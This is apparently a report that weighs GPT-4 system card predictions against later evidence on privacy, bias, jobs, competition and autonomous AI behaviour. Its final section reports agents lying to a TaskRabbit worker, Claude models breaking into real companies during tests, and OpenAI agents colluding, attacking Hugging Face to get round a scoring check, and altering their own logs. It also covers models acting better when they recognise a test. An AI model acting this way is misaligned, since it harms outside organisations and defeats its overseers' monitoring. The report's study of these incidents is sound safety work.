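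OpenAI predicted this harm only in general terms. The GPT-4 system card warned that the model invents facts, which implied that it would invent some about people, but the card's privacy discussion concerned true information that a model might reveal. Removing accurate personal data from the training set does not prevent false statements, and may leave a model with less information to use when someone asks about a person.

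### Italy's fine and its annulment

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over both kinds of information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to apply it forcefully to ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, after press reports of the data exposure, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes, including a public information campaign.

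In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 exposure, had not identified a legal basis before training on personal data, and had not told people clearly enough what it did with their data. It also faulted OpenAI for having no system to check users' ages and for not running the information campaign. ABC News reported the fine in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* when the Garante announced it that December.

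The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It had suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court based its decision on which country's regulator was responsible. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its penalty case on 26 January.

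The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, and said it had sent its files on continuing violations to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, and held that the Garante was entitled to open the case but should have handed all of it to the Irish regulator as soon as the Dublin base was recognised.

In the court's written reasons, the judge accepted OpenAI's objection on jurisdiction, which does not settle whether it was lawful to train ChatGPT on personal data. The day after the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it more broadly, as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The Garante's findings still record what an investigator concluded, but they have no legal force as a penalty and should not count as proof that OpenAI broke the law.

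OpenAI's system card disclosed that the training data might include publicly available personal information, but presented this as a matter of what information the model might contain. It did not address the question the Garante raised, which was whether OpenAI had been allowed to use the data at all.

### Stereotypes, refusals and decisions

OpenAI was more pessimistic about bias than about privacy. It wrote that both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch continued to reinforce social biases, including demeaning stereotypes of some marginalised groups. Some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. GPT-4-launch agreed to help write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race, and added only a caveat.

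The card contained much less about decisions on jobs, loans or other opportunities. OpenAI said that its tests had concentrated on how the model portrayed groups, and that using the model for such decisions required careful evaluation across groups. It banned using its models for high-risk government decisions, such as those in criminal justice and migration. It also warned that a model could refuse requests unequally, for example by declining to write discriminatory text about one group but agreeing to write it about another.

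Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported results that looked far more reassuring. When given prompts about 13 minority groups, the largest Llama 2 model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time before it was trained as a chatbot and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 why such a score can mislead. They gave language models, including GPT-4, passages in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the people who had written them, without mentioning race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to recommend convicting these speakers or sentencing them to death. The models were much more positive when asked directly about Black people. Training on human feedback had reduced the prejudice they expressed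 openly, but not the prejudice they showed in response to dialect.

The hypothetical trials are good evidence that a model's polite statements about a group do not predict how it will treat someone who sounds like a member of that group. They are not a forecast of court decisions, because the models were given little more than a few lines of text.

### How a polite model can decide unequally

A toxicity test and a test of decisions measure different quantities. The toxicity rate is the share of a model's outputs that contain abusive language. A bias audit instead compares the share of favourable decisions for two groups, p_A and p_B, when the applications are otherwise the same. Suppose that an employer gives a model 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the names, and it recommends interviews for 300 people under one set of names and 210 under the other. If every rejection letter is courteous,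 the toxicity rate is zero. Yet the selection ratio is

p_B / p_A = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7,

which is below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. No individual letter contains anything for a toxicity filter to catch, because the inequality appears only when someone compares many decisions.

Small biases matter more when employers are selective. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and it marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in any single score. If an employer sets an interview cutoff that 10% of the favoured group pass, 8.4% of the other group will pass. If the cutoff is raised so that only 1% of the favoured group pass, 0.76% of the other group will, which makes their chances about a quarter lower.

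Audits of CV screening have found such gaps, though the disadvantaged group has varied. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models tended to give women higher scores, and Black men lower scores, than comparable candidates. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best applicants, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Instructions not to discriminate, which had seemed to work in simpler tests, did not remove these gaps.

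The two studies disagree on how models treat Black men, so an employer can't assume that a model is fair, and can't correct for a known bias by adding a fixed number of points. The employer has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test when the provider updates the model. OpenAI gave similar advice in 2023.

OpenAI was right that GPT-4 would reinforce stereotypes and right to warn about decisions on opportunities, but it did not predict the size or direction of the gaps. There is less evidence on unequal refusals. In 2024, Victoria Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused some requests for forbidden information more often when the user claimed to be young, female or Asian American. This supports OpenAI's warning, but the study tested an earlier model and looked at who was asking, whereas OpenAI's example concerned whom the text was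 about. Meta's score may well have been accurate for abusive language, but it was not evidence that the model treated people fairly.

Removing names from applications would not be enough to prevent unequal treatment. Hofmann and colleagues found unequal treatment without giving the models anyone's name, and Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could usually infer a writer's sex and age from ordinary comments. An employer who deletes an applicant's sex and age from a CV may still reveal them to the model through the writing in the cover letter.

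## Jobs and competition: official statistics and company records

OpenAI was the only one of the three developers to discuss at length how language models might replace workers. In the GPT-4 card, it wrote that GPT-4 or later models may automate certain jobs and displace workers, and that wages may decline because the model competes on cost. It also expected an impact over time on "even jobs that have historically required years of experience and education", such as legal services.

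OpenAI makes a stronger claim with "expect" than with "may", but "impact" is vague. It applies to a law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot, whether the firm keeps them all or dismisses half. OpenAI also cited research in which models helped call-centre staff, writers and programmers to do their jobs. Statistics on employment and pay can show which of these effects has been more common.

### The employment gap among young workers

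The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. The exposure ratings came from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to produce them.

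Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall is

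1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19,

or 19%. About half of this gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Resignations and dismissals became rarer after 2022, and the gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners.

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. If demand for work such as bookkeeping had simply collapsed, these experienced workers would have lost jobs along with younger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, and found that youth employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the model. They found no similar pattern in occupations where users tend to work through tasks with it.

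Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, so the researchers repeated the comparison while holding some of these differences constant. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Held constant | Relative change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
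|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Holding education constant changes the estimate the most. Education is hard to separate from exposure because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workers in any of the least exposed occupations. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect, and the first row is the better estimate. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. The interval in the last row includes both zero and a gap as large as the original one.

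The gap is also much larger in ADP's records than in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's records but by 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. ADP's sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country, so the 19% figure does not apply nationally.

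### The rival explanation: remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The share of new hires who were at the start of their careers had fallen about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries (Fortune, 2026). They argue that it is too early to blame AI for this, because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Remote work could plausibly be the cause, since beginners learn from the people sitting near them and are harder to train at a distance.

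Statisticians call the problem omitted variable bias. Let β be the true effect of AI exposure on young people's employment, and γ the effect of remote work. Let δ be the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups in the share of jobs that people can do from home. A study that ignores remote work then measures

β + γδ.

If remote work reduces employment by 20 points and δ is 0.9, the study's estimate will be a fall of 18 points even if AI had no effect.

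The timing favours remote work as an explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that allow remote work, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

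Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats this as evidence against AI as the main cause. The rise also counts against the remote-work explanation, because people without degrees rarely have jobs they can do from home.

The ADP records fit the remote-work explanation less well. Holding remote work constant shrinks the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Youth employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that Lambert and Schindler reached a different result because they used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payrolls. Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Deming thinks the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate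 digital tasks, which a model could then take over more easily.

### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure measures what a model could do in an occupation, not whether workers there use one. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and law. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

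Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over the same period:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (N₁ − N₀).

A is the average outcome for people who adopted chatbots, and N is the average for those who did not. The numbers 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after ChatGPT. The subtraction matters because adopters already differed from non-adopters. Adopters whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-adopters, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT. The estimated effect on earnings was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction.

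Early-career jobs also declined in several of these occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The data rule out an effect of more than about a third of a percentage point on the early-career share of employment at workplaces that encouraged them. About 43% of workplaces did, so chatbot adoption there could explain a fall of at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) in the overall share. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so other causes account for at least three quarters of it.

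This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline in entry-level jobs, but it has two limitations. The data end in 2024, before agents could do much office work, whereas the American gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The method would also miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If workplaces with and without chatbots all did this, the method would still find no difference between them. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility but consider spillovers between the two groups small, partly because 99.5% of non-adopters told them that AI had not affected their earnings.

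### Experience, education and the law

OpenAI mentioned experience and education together, as if a model would have to substitute for both. The ADP records suggest that the two protect workers differently. Youth employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on skills learned on the job. If AI is the cause, it has mostly affected educated people without experience. OpenAI noted that automation had historically affected some groups more than others, but it did not mention beginners, the group with the clearest sign of harm.

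The claim about law is correct about how lawyers work, since most young lawyers now use AI and many court filings show signs of it. There is little evidence that experienced lawyers have lost their jobs because of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or employment among legal professionals, although their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

The warning that wages might fall has so far proved overstated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Their data exclude bonuses and pay in shares, and employers seldom cut pay quickly, so wages could still fall later.

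The verdict on displacement is "not testable" for now. Employers have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but the evidence does not establish how much AI contributed. Repeating the Danish survey with 2026 data would help a great deal, because it would cover the period in which the American gap widened and models became able to complete longer tasks.

### OpenAI's warning about a race

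OpenAI was also concerned that releasing a system like GPT-4 would set off a race between developers, lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

OpenAI hired forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's release would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. They expected a further six-month delay and quieter publicity to reduce the risk of acceleration. OpenAI did not name the indicators, so nobody outside the company can check the forecasts against them. OpenAI also doubted that quieter publicity would do much when a release gave people new abilities that were easy to use.

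The race that OpenAI warned about had already started when it published the warning. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and within weeks *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". By February 2023, Google had announced a rival called Bard, and Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft revealed that Bing had been using an early version of it for five weeks.

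### Release dates, testing time and late cards

OpenAI has released new generations of its models faster since then. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5. These intervals are only a rough measure of speed because OpenAI chooses its own version numbers. Better tools could also have shortened them without any pressure from rivals.

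Time for safety testing is a more direct measure. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The report relied mostly on unnamed sources. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can make a shorter test just as thorough, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

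The dates on system cards don't depend on anonymous accounts. The table shows how long after a model's release its developer published a card.

| Model | Release | Delay before the card |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4, in Bing | February 2023 | About 5 weeks |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | None |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No card |
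| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 6 weeks |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and some have partial excuses. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* concentrates on the model's voice features, which most users received only after the card came out. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not among the most advanced models. But OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) appeared on the day of release, so prompt publication was possible even while companies were competing. A late card leaves customers using a model for weeks without knowing what the tests found, though it does not prove that the testing was late.

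### Promises that depend on competitors

The clearest evidence that competition affects safety standards is in the developers' policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and an assessment that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

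Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that follows such a rule will keep going in a close race, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. Anthropic's reasoning is easy to follow, since a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But if every developer reasons this way, none will stop, which is the dynamic OpenAI described in 2023.

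Other standards rose during the same period. Jailbreaks for biological misuse became much harder to find in some models, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards before they had proof of danger. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic stopped some riskier training for several weeks that year. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause and, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

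These pauses followed incidents with the companies' own models. They show that a developer will stop after something has gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would delay a release just to test for longer. That September, Dario Amodei also published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to coordinate its speed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Their appeal suggests that neither company thought it could slow down for long by itself.

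The warning that racing could lower safety standards came true for testing time, publication and promises to stop, but not for safeguards against misuse. This leaves open how much GPT-4's release contributed.

### Demand for rival products abroad

OpenAI expected GPT-4's international effect to come mainly through greater demand for competing products in other countries. That demand grew. When OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in mid-2024, Alibaba and other Chinese companies quickly offered to move OpenAI's customers to their own models. In January 2025, an app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app on American iPhones. In response, Altman said OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

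The prediction was right about the direction of change. OpenAI's claim that this would be the most likely effect is harder to judge, because its list of accelerants also included government innovation policies and export controls. Chinese companies had reasons to build their own models even without GPT-4.

### What a delay would have changed

The forecasters' prediction remains "not testable" because nobody can observe how AI developers would have raced each other if GPT-4 had been released later. Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workplaces that used chatbots with those that did not, but every AI developer learned about GPT-4 on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to use for comparison.

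We can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had delayed GPT-4, and opposite outcomes are plausible. Without GPT-4 to catch up with, Anthropic and Meta might have taken longer over Claude 2 and Llama 2, which came out in July 2023. Or they might have released them on the same dates because ChatGPT had already convinced them to hurry, and OpenAI, seeing its lead disappear, might have rushed GPT-4 out before September. The forecasters' answer assumes something closer to the first outcome. It may be right, but their record of accuracy comes from events whose outcomes people could later observe.

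Company records could narrow the plausible answers. If a rival's internal plans moved a release forward or cut testing time soon after 14 March 2023, and gave GPT-4 as the reason, that would be good evidence that the launch sped up the race. If the plans had already changed in December 2022, ChatGPT would be the more likely cause, and delaying GPT-4 would probably have achieved less than the forecasters expected.

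## Autonomous behaviour: evaluations and incident investigations

Most of the risks covered so far begin with a person or company deciding how to use a model. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI also considered whether a model might do harm that nobody had asked for. It worried about models that act on long-term plans and pursue goals nobody had specified. Its main concern was "power-seeking", in which a model gathers power and resources.

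OpenAI argued that a model could do this without any desire for power, because more resources and less interference make almost any goal easier to reach. Suppose a model has a probability p of finishing its task, and breaking into another computer would raise that to q. If training has rewarded only finished tasks, the break-in is worthwhile whenever q is greater than p. To prevent it, training or instructions must add a penalty c that outweighs the gain:

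c > q − p.

The gain is largest when the model has almost no chance of finishing the task by permitted means.

### What the Alignment Research Center tested

The Alignment Research Center connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran in a loop. The model reasoned in writing and produced code, the program ran the code and returned the result, and the model generated its next step. It could also delegate work to copies of itself. The Center investigated whether this system, running on a cloud service with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

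The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible plans, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The Center found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

In the best-known test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

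The exchange showed that GPT-4 could invent a lie that served its task, and that a person might act on the lie. It didn't show that GPT-4 could hire someone unaided, because a researcher operated the web browser on the model's instructions, as the Center explained soon afterwards. It also didn't show how often GPT-4 would lie, because OpenAI chose the example for the card.

The Alignment Research Center had tested only earlier versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. Its evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, filled part of this gap by testing the launch version. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. GPT-4-launch completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early, but the agents managed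 only the easiest ones. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not fine-tune these models would come close to building an agent that could survive and spread on its own.

OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 therefore held for the model in the form most customers could use. Nobody has published a comparable test of GPT-4 fine-tuned for these tasks, though OpenAI had listed one as a necessary next step.

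### The warning about tools

In a separate section of the card, OpenAI warned that a model's risks depend on what people connect it to. One red teamer gave GPT-4 tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules and checking what suppliers sold. GPT-4 used them to find chemicals for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound.

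Buying the chemical was harder than finding it, because the supplier asked the red teamer for a university or laboratory address. The parcel still reached the red teamer's home, and OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made an exception or a mistake.

From this demonstration, OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful systems in the settings where they will operate. It also wanted them to look for harmful feedback loops, including those between AI systems, and to leave a margin of safety. This was one of the most useful warnings in the card. The demonstration used ordinary tools, and GPT-4 had no special training for the task, so a reader could have inferred that a model's abilities would grow whenever someone gave it new tools. The experiments in which GPT-4 exploited known software flaws confirmed this within about a year.

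### Self-replication skills and test awareness

The UK AI Security Institute has since tested some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on these self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified environments and covered separate parts of the process, such as obtaining money or computing power. An agent on the open internet would have to complete all the parts in sequence without anyone stopping it, so a 60% score does not mean it would succeed 60% of the time.

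These tests measure what a model can do when asked. Finding out what it does unprompted is harder, because models increasingly recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often in its reasoning, and the researchers found that recognising a test made it break fewer rules.

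A simple calculation shows the problem. Let b be a model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test, a the rate when it does, and r the share of tests that it recognises. Researchers will measure

(1 − r)b + ra.

A model might misbehave 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested. If the share of tests it recognises rose from 10% to 60%, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 9.1% to 4.6%, but it would still misbehave 10% of the time in situations it thought were real.

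### Claude's break-ins during tests

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of the 141,006 test runs the company checked. Anthropic checked the runs after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

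Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, Claude eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Anthropic's general explanation is that Claude assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

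In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, Claude had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, taking the date, 2026, as evidence. As a small step in the hacking exercise, it also tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed for an account. Raising money was one of the abilities the Alignment Research Center had looked for in GPT-4.

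In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was its newest, but acknowledged that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it comes across a real system, because Anthropic did not report in how many runs Claude could have come across one.

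Anthropic investigated the incidents with Irregular and was discussing an outside review by METR when it published its account. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Claude "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, but Anthropic says Claude used a connection that was already open and did not deliberately try to escape. Anthropic's explanation is convincing for how the break-ins started, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

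### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, powered most or all of the others.

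Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI identified three causes: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their work.

The figures support the first cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

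OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. During a training run that helped produce the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use. They had been leaving each other messages since May.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff linked it to agents using shared software to pass messages, but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that software. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as missed warnings. OpenAI acknowledged that some could have prompted an earlier response.

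CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its main findings. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, but could not question the research model. OpenAI decided which dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from the published report. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

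This was an unusually close look at a developer's failure, but it did not cover how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the training history. METR's records suggest that there is a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies and called for independent investigations of the most serious ones.

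### Why the agents attacked

METR looked for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives, so the numbers add up to more than 100.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gaining access to the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
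| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to reject flags obtained by cheating, so they attacked another company to get around that check. OpenAI had not set up the check, and the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

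METR estimated that about 60% of the agents in its sample were mainly trying to understand the scoring, and that only about 30% were mainly looking for answers to the test. Early accounts had focused on the search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported it in July, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as searching for solutions.

These estimates are uncertain. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review it. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. An agent's written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of what caused its behaviour.

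The evidence that agents recognised the attack as unauthorised is stronger, because it appears directly in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. METR found one agent that refused to take part and between three and six that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

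The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scoring program rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts it received, or about 7%. All were small tests, but METR could not rule out more skilful tampering that it had missed.

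### Power-seeking or faulty tests

The attack on Hugging Face fits OpenAI's 2023 description of power-seeking in important ways. The agents collected credentials, computing resources and administrator access because these might help with their goal. Some gathered them for the group without a clear idea of how they would be useful. OpenAI had argued that power-seeking would arise as a means to other ends, so its description still applies even though the original goal was a test score. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

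The description fits the agents' behaviour badly on self-preservation. OpenAI expected a system to protect its own existence because it cannot reach its goal if it stops running. Some agents instead risked or ended their own runs to give others information about the scoring program. Many of these agents believed they had already lost their chance to pass, so they had little left to protect. Still, METR did not record self-preservation as a motive.

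The test conditions are one reason not to treat the incidents as power-seeking. OpenAI and Anthropic had both instructed their models to hack and had removed safeguards included in the versions customers use. OpenAI had also unintentionally set impossible tasks, and Anthropic had given Claude false information about its surroundings. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

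Faulty tests explain why the agents began looking for a way around their tasks, but not why hundreds continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds, or why similar behaviour had been increasing in training for weeks. Impossible tasks and wrong instructions are also common outside laboratories. An office worker might ask an agent for a file that no longer exists, and the agent should report that it can't find it.

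The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but less so for large groups of agents. It would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent found the working credentials that started the attack and later found the flaw that hundreds of others used. The attack might still have failed with fewer agents willing to cooperate, but the risk would not necessarily have fallen a hundredfold.

OpenAI's prediction was therefore correct about acquiring resources. OpenAI had called the risk "speculative" and said it might become possible with sufficiently advanced systems. About three years later, its own agents were taking resources that nobody had authorised them to use, and they did so in pursuit of an assigned task, as OpenAI had predicted. Anthropic's incidents support the prediction much less, because most of the behaviour followed from a false belief about the environment.

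The claim about self-replication cannot be tested yet. Models have become much better at the separate skills it requires, but Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of the test environment. The motives METR recorded at Hugging Face were about the test and the other agents.

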